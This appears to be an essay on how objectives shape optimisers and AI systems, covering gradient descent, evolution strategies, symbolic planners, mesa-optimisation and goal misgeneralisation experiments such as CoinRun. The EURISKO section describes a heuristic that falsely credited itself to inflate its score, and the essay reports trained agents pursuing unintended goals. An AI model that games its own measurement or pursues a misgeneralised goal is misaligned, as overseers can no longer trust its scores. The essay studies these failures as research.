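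For some losses, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. This is true of convex functions, which are shaped like a single bowl, and of a few wider classes for which Garrigos and Gower's *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) collects proofs and rates of convergence. The loss of a neural network is usually not convex, but *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) reports earlier proofs that if a network with one hidden layer is wide enough and its starting weights are varied enough, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps can converge only to global minima of the training loss. The paper extends this result to more kinds of network, including a single attention layer, a component of language models.

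*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves that, outside a set of weights with zero volume, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. It also notes that gradient descent may still approach points inside that set, so the result does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. The tilted loss shows how this could happen. Its worse minimum is a single point, which has zero volume, but gradient descent reaches it from half the plane, or nearly half.

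The learning rate α that programmers use is also often too large for these proofs. If the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature S, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by |1 − αS|, so the weights diverge when S is above 2/α. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports experiments in which the largest curvature rises to about 2/α during training and stays near that value, without the weights diverging. The paper compares this process to minimising the loss under a limit on curvature, which the programmer sets, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing α.

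This limit also influences which of several perfect solutions gradient descent finds. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) analyses networks with so many weights that whole regions of weight settings have the lowest possible loss. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and should return the input unchanged. If the loss is ½(ab − 1)², every pair with ab = 1 is perfect, and the curvature at such a pair is a² + b². With α = 0.5 the limit is 4, so gradient descent can settle at a = b = 1, where the curvature is 2, but it is unstable near a = 4 and b = 0.25, where the curvature is about 16. These two networks behave identically, but larger networks with equal losses may behave differently, as with the mouse that learns to find the cheese and the mouse that learns to find the corner, and the objective cannot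 explain which of them training produces.

Sometimes programmers have to change the objective before gradient descent can work. Weissmann's example of a loss for classification is the fraction of wrong answers. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Programmers therefore minimise something smoother, such as the average of −ln q from the mouse example, with q now the probability of the right answer. Minimising this loss can favour a network that gets more answers wrong. On three yes-or-no questions, a network with q = 0.51 on each gets them all right and has a loss of 0.67, while one with q = 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4 gets one wrong and has a loss of only 0.31.

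### The objective that evolution strategies climb

Evolution strategies need only scores, so they can use the fraction of wrong answers directly. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) trains networks with a simple version. The program starts from weights θ, makes many copies, adds a different random change σε to each, and tests them. Each ε is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. The program then moves θ towards the copies that scored well.

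If F is the fitness function, the average score of the copies is J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]. To find its gradient, let z = θ + σε be the weights of a copy. Their probability density is

p(z) = constant × exp(−|z − θ|²/2σ²).

The score F(z) of a given copy does not depend on θ. Moving θ only changes how likely each copy is, and

∇p(z) = p(z)(z − θ)/σ² = p(z)ε/σ.

Multiplying by F(z) and adding up over all z gives

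∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε)ε].

The program estimates the right-hand side by averaging Fε/σ over its copies. This requires no slope of F, which can even have jumps.

But the function whose slope this measures is J, not F. Salimans and colleagues describe J as a blurred version of the original objective, and the blur can change which candidate is best. Suppose there is one weight, and fitness is 10 on an interval of width 0.1, 6 on a distant interval of width 2, and 0 everywhere else. The average scores of populations centred on each peak are:

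| σ | Narrow peak, height 10 | Wide peak, height 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.02 | 9.9 | 6.0 |

With σ = 1, only about 4 per cent of the copies land on the narrow peak, so J is ten times higher at the wide peak. The process may still miss the wide peak, because it climbs J by local steps and J still has a small hill around the narrow peak.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a ring of high fitness surrounds a small hole where fitness is zero. With σ = 0.16, the centre of the population settles in the hole because most of the copies land on the ring. Using the centre as the finished system would therefore give the lowest possible fitness. With σ = 0.002, the population settles at the edge of the hole, much as ordinary gradient following does.

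The title of that paper seems to conflict with *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020). A finite difference estimates a slope by comparing the scores at two nearby points. Since ε averages zero, subtracting F(θ) from every score leaves the average update unchanged. The 2020 paper shows that the estimates with and without this subtraction converge as the population grows. But the comparison gives the slope of F only if the points are close together. With σ = 1, the estimate would still give the slope of J, even with an infinite population.

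Salimans and colleagues change the objective again by replacing each score with its rank in the population, which reduces the influence of outliers. If nine copies score 10, a tenth gets the same credit for scoring 11 as for scoring 1,000, so the program is no longer maximising the average score.

### Mutation as gradient descent

A simpler kind of evolution does follow the original loss. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that it is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise when mutations are very small. Neuroevolution is the breeding of neural networks, but this version uses only one. At each step, the program adds a small random number, with mean 0 and variance σ², to every weight. If the loss changes by Δ, the program keeps the mutation with probability min(1, e^(−βΔ)), so it always accepts an improvement and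 sometimes accepts a worse network. A higher β makes it less likely to accept a worse one.

With one weight, the reason is easy to see. Suppose the loss rises to the right with slope s. The program accepts every mutation to the left. It rejects a mutation of size ε to the right with a probability of about βsε, which removes βsε² of rightward movement on average. Half of all mutations are to the right, so the average movement per step is

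−½βσ²s.

This is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2. When β is infinite, the program accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss. The average movement then still follows the gradient downhill, but its length is σ/√(2π) regardless of how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues simulated training neural networks by mutation and compared the results with gradient descent. For a network with 90 weights trained to reproduce a sine curve, the average over 1,000 mutation runs stayed close to gradient descent. The average over 100 runs also stayed close for a deep network with 7,489 weights, but not when the mutations were a thousand times larger.

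The theorem requires a loss that depends only on the weights and is evaluated without randomness, and it does not cover schemes that change a network's structure or let members of a population interact. The equivalence holds only on average, and if β is finite, individual runs can stray far from the gradient descent path even when every mutation is tiny. On the tilted loss above, some runs from y = 0.2 would end near the better minimum and others near the worse one. Their average weights would lie somewhere between the two and match neither gradient descent nor any typical run.

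In the long run, a program with finite β visits weights with a frequency proportional to e^(−βℓ), where ℓ is the loss. With β = 1,000, it spends about 22,000 times as long near one setting as in a region of equal volume where the loss is 0.01 higher. It will eventually reach the best weights and then leave them again. With infinite β, it cannot cross a hill in the loss by small steps, so it is not guaranteed to reach the best weights.

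The theorem doesn't cover the mouse's genome of eight moves, because changing "left" to "up" is not a small mutation. Breeding will still find a perfect genome with probability 1 if one mutation can turn any genome into any other and the program always keeps the best genome so far. Random guessing has the same guarantee, and would need about 341 guesses on average to find one of the 192 reliable genomes. The guarantee also assumes exact fitness measurements, which the mouse's ten random trials don't provide.

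### Selection without a fixed score

The replicator equation describes selection in a large population without mutation. If xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ its fitness, and φ the mean fitness of the population, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ), with φ = Σ xᵢfᵢ.

Types that do better than the average become more common. If each fitness is constant, the mean changes at the rate

dφ/dt = Σ fᵢxᵢ(fᵢ − φ) = Σ xᵢfᵢ² − φ²,

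which is the variance of fitness. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the types present at the start remains. Suppose 1 per cent of genomes score 10 and the rest score 6. The mean starts at 6.04 and approaches 10. If no genome scored 10 at the start, selection alone could not create one.

Fitness often depends on who else is in the population. Suppose each member plays rock, paper or scissors against random others, gaining 1 for a win and losing 1 for a defeat. The fitness of paper is the share of rock minus the share of scissors, and the other two follow the same pattern. Every win is another member's defeat, so mean fitness is always 0. Paper spreads when rock is common, then scissors spreads, then rock again. The product of the three shares stays constant, so the population cycles forever from any uneven mixture of all three.

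In rock-paper-scissors, no fixed score can rank every winner above its loser, because paper would have to score higher than rock, rock higher than scissors, and scissors higher than paper. We can still calculate each strategy's fitness at any moment, and selection favours the strategies that are fitter at that moment, but the resulting changes don't produce overall progress.

Selection can also lower mean fitness. Suppose two cooperators who meet get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defectors always do better than cooperators in the same population, so they take over, and if almost everyone cooperated at the start, mean fitness falls from nearly 3 to 1. Selection lowers the mean here even though defectors always rank above cooperators, unlike in the constant-fitness case, where it raised the mean.

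*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that every symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a transitive game, each player v has a rating r(v) and its result against w is r(v) − r(w), so training against any fixed opponent amounts to maximising r. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each player's wins and losses average out to zero over all opponents. Self-play, in which a system trains against its latest version, works well if the transitive part dominates. Otherwise each version may beat the last without the series improving overall, which can also happen in coevolving populations.

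A designer can still write an objective for a cyclic game, for example by scoring a strategy on its average result against the opponent that does best against it. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock scores −1. Choosing each move a third of the time scores 0, the highest possible, but self-play does not climb this score.

### Two networks with opposite aims

In a generative adversarial network, one network, the generator, produces outputs such as images, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each is trained by gradient descent on its own loss, which also depends on the other network's weights.

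Two players with one number each are enough to show the problem. One controls x and wants to make xy small, while the other controls y and wants to make it large. Following their gradients in very small steps, they move according to

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

If −y and x were the slopes of some function G(x, y), then differentiating the first by y and the second by x would give the same result, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The first gives −1 and the second gives 1, so there is no such G. When the players move continuously, x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so they circle (0, 0). With finite steps of size α, each round multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α², so they spiral outwards.

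*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) separates how players' updates depend on each other into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero, all the players are in effect descending one function. If the symmetric part is zero, as when one player sets x to minimise xy and the other sets y to maximise it, a quantity such as x² + y² stays constant and the players can cycle. Most games have both parts. Opposite aims alone do not produce cycles. If one player sets x to minimise x² + y² and the other sets y to maximise it, each player's slope is independent of the other's position, and together they descend x² − y².

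Without a common function, progress is hard to measure, because a discriminator's falling loss may only mean that the generator has got worse. Balduzzi and colleagues add a correction to the updates that steers them towards stable points, and in a basic test with generative adversarial networks it converged quickly where the plain updates failed. As with rock-paper-scissors, one can also give the generator an ordinary objective by scoring it against the best possible discriminator. Similarly, if y can range from −1 to 1, the worst case for x is |x|, which is lowest at 0. For the generator, however, this would mean training a new discriminator for every candidate.

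The obstacles to optimisation therefore follow the method more closely than the family. A* runs out of memory because it keeps alternatives. Gradient descent and small mutations both get stuck because they keep no alternatives, even though mutation belongs to evolutionary computing. Evolution strategies blur the objective, which mutation of a single network does not do. Cycling comes from the interaction between learners and can occur in all three families. Two planners with perfect search will cycle through rock, paper and scissors if each computes the best reply to the other's last move. If one planner's move is held fixed, the other has an ordinary objective and reaches its maximum at once.

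## Inspecting the program: goals in symbolic systems

We can check whether a planner contains its objective by reading its code. One of the oldest planners is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon (1958) described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. GPS uses means-ends analysis, comparing the current state with the goal and looking for an action, called an operator, that would reduce the difference. If the operator's preconditions do not yet hold, GPS makes satisfying them a new goal and repeats the comparison.

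Norvig (1991) rewrote the method in *gps1.lisp* as a few short Lisp functions. In his example, a parent wants to get a child to school, but the car needs a new battery. The goal is a single condition, "son at school". Driving would achieve it but requires a working car. A repair shop can install a battery if it knows about the problem and has the money. To tell the shop, the parent has to telephone, which requires the number, which requires a phone book. The program works backwards from the goal through these requirements and arrives at six actions: look up the number, telephone the shop, explain the problem, hand over the money, have the battery installed and drive.

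The main function takes the state, the goals and the operators as separate inputs, and the search code contains no references to schools or cars. If the parent changes the goal to "shop knows problem", the same code stops after the first three actions.

### STRIPS and the three blocks

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, planned a similar program for a robot that moves around rooms and pushes boxes. The debt to GPS was partly personal, since Fikes had come from Carnegie Mellon the year before, trained in what Fikes and Nilsson later called a GPS-based tradition. A small table can hold the state of a puzzle, but a robot needs many facts about objects, open spaces and boundaries. STRIPS therefore stores its picture of the world as a list of logical statements, and the goal is one more statement. The task of pushing a box to place b becomes

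∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)),

which means that something is a box and is at b. Any box will do. A theorem prover then tries to derive the goal from the list. If it succeeds, the program has reached the goal. If it fails after a set amount of effort, the unfinished proof indicates which facts are missing, and STRIPS looks for an operator that would supply them.

Each operator has a name, a precondition and two lists of effects. The add list contains the statements that become true when the robot acts, and the delete list those that may stop being true. Everything else stays the same, which saves the programmer a lot of work. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the programmer had to write separate axioms for whatever an action didn't change, for example that objects stay where they are when the robot walks past them.

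A problem with three blocks shows how such a planner can have the right goal and still pursue it badly. Block C stands on block A, and block B is on the table. The goal is to put A on B and B on C. Gerald Sussman used this problem in 1973 to describe his planner HACKER, and researchers have since set blocks problems for evolved programs and language models. Tate (1975) works through Sussman's problem in his doctoral thesis with two operators. One clears a block by removing everything above it, which is always possible. The other puts one block on another, which requires both to be clear.

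Suppose the planner deals with "A on B" first and then with "B on C":

| Step | Position afterwards | A on B? | B on C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C on A, B on the table | No | No |
| Clear A | All three on the table | No | No |
| Put A on B | A on B, C on the table | Yes | No |
| Clear B | All three on the table | No | No |
| Put B on C | B on C, A on the table | No | Yes |
| Put A on B | A on B, B on C | Yes | Yes |

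A planner that deals with each subgoal only once stops after the fourth step, with A on the table. It has to clear B before moving it, and doing so undoes the first subgoal. The other order also fails, because the planner puts B on C while C is still on A, and then has to take the whole pile apart to reach A.

The solution is to interleave the two subgoals. The planner starts on "A on B" by clearing A, interrupts that subgoal to put B on C, and then puts A on B. The table already contains these three steps. The table's second and third steps cancel out, because clearing B only restores the position that clearing A had produced.

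*Exercise 10.8*, a textbook problem, attributes the name "Sussman anomaly" to the fact that planners of the early 1970s could not solve it. In Tate's account, however, STRIPS does reach the goal, by the five steps in the table, because it returns to "A on B" without detecting that it has already achieved it once. HACKER protects finished subgoals, so it detects the conflict and reverses the order. It then meets a second conflict, allows the violation, and produces the same five steps. The five-step plan passes the goal test just as the three-step plan does, because the test checks only whether both conditions hold at the end. But such recovery is possible only if the planner can rebuild what an earlier step destroyed. In Keys and Boxes, another puzzle Tate mentions, the conflicts would prevent a planner like STRIPS from finding any solution.

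A stricter program does worse on the blocks. The final version of GPS in Norvig's *gps.lisp* (1991) tries the subgoals in both orders and accepts a plan only if all of them hold at the end. *Ex4.5 WarrenのWARPLAN その1* (2008), a blog post, reports that running it on this problem returned NIL, meaning it found no plan. Tate's own planner, INTERPLAN, responds to a conflict by moving the troublesome precondition earlier. If it starts with "B on C" and finds that clearing A undoes this, it can clear A first, which leads to the three-step plan. All these programs have the same goal, so the differences in their results come from how they search.

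The difficulty remains when the goal is written as a number. Let J be the number of subgoals that hold. Once A is clear, putting A on B raises J from 0 to 1, but J must then fall back to 0 before it can reach 2, because B cannot move until A is taken off it. A program that never let J fall would be stuck there, much like gradient descent in the worse of two minima. Putting B on C instead also raises J to 1, and the next move can raise it to 2, but J is the same after either first move and so gives no reason to prefer this one.

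### Editing the goal

INTERPLAN receives its goal as one line:

`GOAL <<ON A B>> <<ON B C>>;`

Suppose somebody replaces it with

`GOAL <<ON A C>> <<ON B A>>;`

The plan is now to clear A, put A on C, and put B on A. Only the first step is the same as before, although the starting position, operators and search code have not changed. The new goal is also easier, because the planner can achieve the two subgoals in the order given without undoing anything.

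One can also keep the original goal and change the facts. The planner needs only two moves if C starts on the table, and none if the blocks already stand in the right order. It has a pursued goal because it steers towards the same outcome from different starting points, and the line of code determines that outcome.

Psychologists run a similar test on animals. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which researchers move the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat stops going to the old place after very little training, the researchers take this as evidence that it has a goal and not merely a habit. They have to infer the goal from how the rat responds to the move, while a programmer can also change a program's goal directly.

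But the planner uses the goal only while it is planning. It outputs a list of three moves, which does not include the goal. If B slips off C after the second move, a robot that only follows the list will put A on B and stop, with B still on the table. To recover, it would have to compare the blocks with the goal again and make a new plan.

### McDermott's objection

In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave their programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he regarded as a major source of simple-minded thinking. He called such names wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine's summary of McDermott's paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that such names describe what the programmer would like the code to do instead of what it does. McDermott's remedy was to give the structure a meaningless name such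 as "G0034" and see whether claims about it were still convincing, according to Envisioning's *wishful mnemonics* (2026). Melanie Mitchell extends the complaint to neural networks in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The scientists who built the Go program AlphaGo know it has no goals in the human sense, but she thinks talking as if it did can mislead the public and unconsciously influence the experts too.

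Norvig's first version of GPS illustrates the problem. In a code comment, he describes the main function as achieving all goals, but it only checks each goal once, in order. Suppose the parent wants to keep her money and get the child to school. The program confirms that she has the money, moves on to the second goal, pays the shop, and reports success. If she lists the goals in the opposite order, the program reports failure because it has no operator that gets the money back. In the first ordering, "have money" was on a list called "goals" but did not affect what the program did. Norvig's final version checks the whole list at the end, so it rejects the plan in both orders.

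This example suggests that we can answer McDermott by testing what a structure does instead of trusting its name. If we replace the word GOAL with G0034 throughout INTERPLAN, every plan stays the same, but if we change what the goal line contains, the plan changes. That alone does not make the line a goal, since moving a block in the starting position or deleting an operator also changes the plan. The goal line differs from these because the plan ends in whatever state the line describes, even when the starting position changes. "Have money" failed this test in Norvig's first program, while the line in INTERPLAN passes it for the blocks.

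Part of the objection still holds, because the planner would work exactly as before if we also replaced ON with G0035. It matches patterns of symbols, and only the people who use it, or a robot attached to it, connect those patterns with actual blocks. The editing test is therefore good evidence that the program steers towards states that fit a formula, but no evidence that it understands the formula or wants anything. McDermott himself did not always avoid the word "goal". Abel and Ho's references list him as a co-author of the 1998 definition of PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which a programmer writes the desired state under that label.

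### Symbolic systems without a goal line

A rule-based expert system may have no comparable goal to edit. Like the driving program with its red-light rule, a medical program may consist of several hundred rules, none of which states its developers' aim of helping patients recover. To make the system give more weight to side effects, a programmer would have to revise the rules drug by drug.

Some expert systems contain what programmers call a goal. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing bacterial infections, worked backwards from a question, such as which organism was responsible, to the rules that could answer it and then to the facts those rules required. This resembles GPS, and changing the question would change what the program did. But the goal was to reach a conclusion, and whether the patient recovered had no effect on how well MYCIN did that.

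Belief-desire-intention agents are closer to planners, at least in name. They keep separate records of their beliefs, goals and adopted plans. In many of these systems, however, a goal is only a signal that starts a stored procedure. *Declarative and Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham et al., 2002) calls this a procedural goal and contrasts it with a declarative goal, which describes a state to bring about.

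The difference becomes clear when something unexpected happens. Suppose the goal "deliver the parcel" starts a procedure for carrying a parcel to room 5. If a colleague has already taken the parcel there, an agent with a purely procedural goal still makes the trip. If the parcel falls off on the way, the agent counts the goal as achieved once the procedure ends. Winikoff and colleagues propose a goal with three parts: a condition for success, a procedure, and a condition for giving up. The agent stops early if the success condition becomes true, and tries again if the procedure ends while the condition is still false. Editing the success condition changes when the agent stops, but the agent can't invent a new way to meet it, because the procedures still come from a library that somebody wrote in advance. These agents therefore fall between a planner and a list of rules.

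In other systems the programmer starts with an explicit goal, but the finished program does not contain it. *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein, 1990) describes such controllers for robots that have to react quickly. The programmer writes a goal and some rules for reducing it to simpler goals and actions. A compiler turns these into a fixed circuit that maps the robot's inputs to its actions. The circuit can respond at once because it does not search for a plan while running.

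For the mouse on the three-by-three grid, a programmer can run the planner from each of the eight squares without cheese, store the first move of each plan, and delete the planner. The resulting list of eight moves must be one of the 16 genomes that take a shortest path from every square, so breeding could have produced the same list. A person who saw only the list could not tell whether it came from a planner or a population.

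A finished system therefore contains its objective only if it still uses that objective when it acts, and symbolic AI includes systems of both kinds. To send the compiled mouse elsewhere, a programmer has to change the original goal and compile it again, just as a breeder of evolved mice would have to change the fitness function and breed again. Compiling is usually much quicker and more predictable than breeding.

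### A heuristic that took the credit

A system whose objective can be read may still fail to serve the purpose behind it. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a symbolic program that looked for interesting concepts in fields such as mathematics and fleet design for a war game. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, and could create new heuristics and modify old ones. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the program recorded that the heuristic had contributed to a valuable discovery.

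Lenat noticed that one of the new heuristics had reached a very high worth, but at first he couldn't see why. The heuristic looked for valuable concepts that the program had just discovered and added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had done none of the work. Because the heuristics could alter the program's code, they could also alter any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where they could not change it.

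EURISKO's scoring rule was explicit, and the program applied it as written. But the rule measured recorded credit, and the heuristics could write to the record. This failure differs from that of the planner whose goal names the wrong square, because in EURISKO the system being scored could change the measurement.

The heuristic was a rule that had a certain effect, and EURISKO made more use of rules with a high worth, whatever had caused it, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the heuristic wanted a high worth. In this respect the program was more like a bred population than a planner. Lenat's story is an anecdote about one heuristic, with no count of how often such things happened. But one case is enough to refute the idea that only neural networks can exploit their objectives, or that writing an objective in readable code prevents it.

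### When a language model writes the goal

Writing a formal goal takes training, and many people would rather describe a task in ordinary language. Some recent systems therefore combine neural and symbolic methods. A language model translates the user's description into PDDL, and a classical planner solves the resulting problem. Any guarantee from the planner's search applies only to the PDDL problem, not to the user's original description.

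Suppose a user asks for A on B and B on C, and the model leaves out the second condition. The planner will return a plan to clear A and put it on B, which is correct for the goal it received. The planner cannot detect the mistake because the shorter goal is also valid.

*Planetarium* (Max Zuo, Francisco Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such errors are, using a benchmark that pairs English descriptions of problems, including blocks problems, with correct PDDL versions. Because the same problem can be written in many ways, an algorithm checked whether two files described the same problem. Of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced, 96.1 per cent followed PDDL's syntax and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. For roughly 70 per cent of the files, a planner would therefore have solved a different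 problem from the one described in English.

These errors include mistakes in the starting position, which the file also describes, as well as in the goal. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its error rate is a poor guide to how current models would perform. But the gap between 94.4 and 24.8 per cent shows why a successful plan is weak evidence of a correct translation, whichever model wrote the file. Using a language model to write the file does have an advantage over asking it for the plan directly, because the goal appears as a short formula before the planner starts. A person who knows the notation can read the formula, add the missing condition and run the planner again.

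## Experiments on networks trained by reinforcement learning

A trained network has no goal line to read. It has weights, and the reward function that helped to set them sits in a separate training program. A simple training rule shows how little of the reward function has to end up in the network. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s. After a run with total reward R, the training program changes the weights w by

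Δw = αR Σ ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ),

where α is the learning rate, the sum covers every step t of the run, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action at that step more likely. A rewarded run therefore makes its own actions more likely in similar situations, and a run without reward changes nothing. If the mouse goes up and finds the cheese, the update strengthens whatever made it go up, which might be the sight of the cheese, the shape of a wall or a tendency to head for the corner.

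During training, the reward R only sets the size of each weight change. The finished network calculates π(a|s) without R, so deleting the reward function after training wouldn't change the network's actions.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the objective that shaped a system from any objective that the system itself uses. People design a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap does not search for ways to do so. Some trained networks might search through possible plans or actions for those that score well on an objective stored inside them. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the stored objective its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective. For example, a network trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red might look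 for red things instead.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that reward is not the optimisation target. He thinks reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which need not be about reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about his argument, cites an objection from the writer gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner and gwern may partly be talking about different algorithms. Turner's argument is mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, as the rule above does. The game-playing system MuZero also learns a model of its environment and searches it for the actions with the best predicted results, so predictions of reward help to determine its moves. Whether training has stopped also matters. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after deployment, an agent with a training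 cut-off only chooses actions, while feedback continues to change a continual learner as it acts.

### Whether training produces a search

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that varied tasks favour networks that search. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose a training program has P bits to spend on a task with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits. The program spends the rest on tuning the network's responses, and has to divide this between the N situations. Each situation then receives

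(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Take P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 situations, the best network does 5 bits of search and gets 997.5 from tuning. With 100 situations it does 50 bits of search and gets 75 from tuning, and with 200 the whole budget goes on building the search.

They give other reasons to expect trained networks to search. A general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a training process that favours simple networks may favour the method. A network with memory can also store the intermediate results of a search. However, a penalty on computing time favours ready-made responses, and gradient descent may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

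The model's weak point is its assumption that every situation needs its own policy. A game can have 100,000 levels and still reward one rule, such as "go right and avoid whatever kills you", on nearly all of them. In Turner's account, a trained network need not run a search. It could consist of many learned responses, each active in the kind of situation where reward strengthened it. Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that the reward need not be inside the network, but the two accounts give researchers different things to look for there, learned responses or a search. Experiments on small networks have found some of both.

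### The coin and the end of the level

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for touching a coin. The layout varied across 100,000 training levels, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers tested the agent with the coin in a random reachable place, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This was among the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, which Koch and colleagues at first called an objective robustness failure.

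The success rate gives a misleading picture of what the agent was doing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moves or jumps to the right got it 55.50 per cent of the time, because coins often lie on the way. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, they watched the agent jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

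As with the mouse whose cheese was always in one corner, the training data did not show which goal was intended. Let R be 1 for getting the coin and R′ be 1 for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, any run that earns one also earns the other, so replacing R with R′ in the update rule gives the same Δw every time. With the same starting weights and random numbers, training on either reward would produce identical networks. The reason the agent goes right must therefore lie in the network's structure and the training method, whose built-in preferences researchers call inductive biases. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to move right because doing so is such a simple rule for choosing actions.

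In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in each maze, so it could not rely on a fixed location. They then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from sometimes getting stuck in a corner, the agent almost always went to the star, so it had generalised by colour and not by shape. It is hard to call either choice a mistake. One could say the same of CoinRun, since nothing in training indicated that the coin mattered more than its location. Koch and colleagues accept that the goals were indistinguishable in training and regard this as the problem, because complex environments are likely to contain many such coincidences.

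An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a useful step toward its reward. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers gave the agent levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

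The part of the CoinRun network most likely to contain something like the reward function was its critic, an output that estimates future reward. The training program uses these estimates to judge actions, but the agent does not use them to choose its actions. In a later version of the study, Koch and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so an agent following them would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Two parts of the same network had therefore learned different goals, since the critic valued the wall while the policy, which chooses the actions, had learned to move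 right.

### Changing the levels instead of the reward

The reward can distinguish R from R′ once they differ on some training levels. Koch and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of training levels, and agents ran past it less often as this share rose. The difference in reward is small. A right-running agent that misses 41 per cent of randomly placed coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' did, loses the reward on fewer than one level in a hundred when 2 per cent of coins are moved.

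*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the training levels. At test time, the agent collected coins wherever they appeared, including places where it had never seen one. This suggests that the training levels do not have to cover every position, as long as they make "go to the end" a worse rule than "go to the coin".

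Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal without giving it any reward information from the new levels. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, compared the old levels with unlabelled images from 50 new ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose the coin function. After further training with it, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, against 65.42 per cent for an agent trained on the average of the two candidates. The results come from the method's developers and cover one game, but they fit the explanation above, because the person's choice supplied information missing from the original training data.

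*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a maze task that Hubinger proposed in 2019, in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner. When the level generator moves the cheese, it puts it in a random place with probability α and in the corner otherwise. Minimax regret judges a policy by its worst shortfall from the best possible result on any level. Suppose α is 0.01 for every level, and a mouse that always runs to the corner never finds cheese elsewhere. That mouse still scores about 0.99 on average, barely less than a mouse that follows the cheese. But its worst regret is 1, because it misses cheese it could have reached on some levels, while the cheese-following mouse has a worst regret of 0. Minimax regret therefore clearly separates the two policies even when levels with cheese outside the corner are rare. If there are no such levels, both mice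 have zero regret and the ambiguity remains.

### Inside the maze network

Koch and colleagues also ran the cheese experiment. They trained a network with the cheese always in the top right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese to random places, and reported that the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They inferred from this behaviour that the goal was to reach the corner, without assuming that the network represented that goal anywhere.

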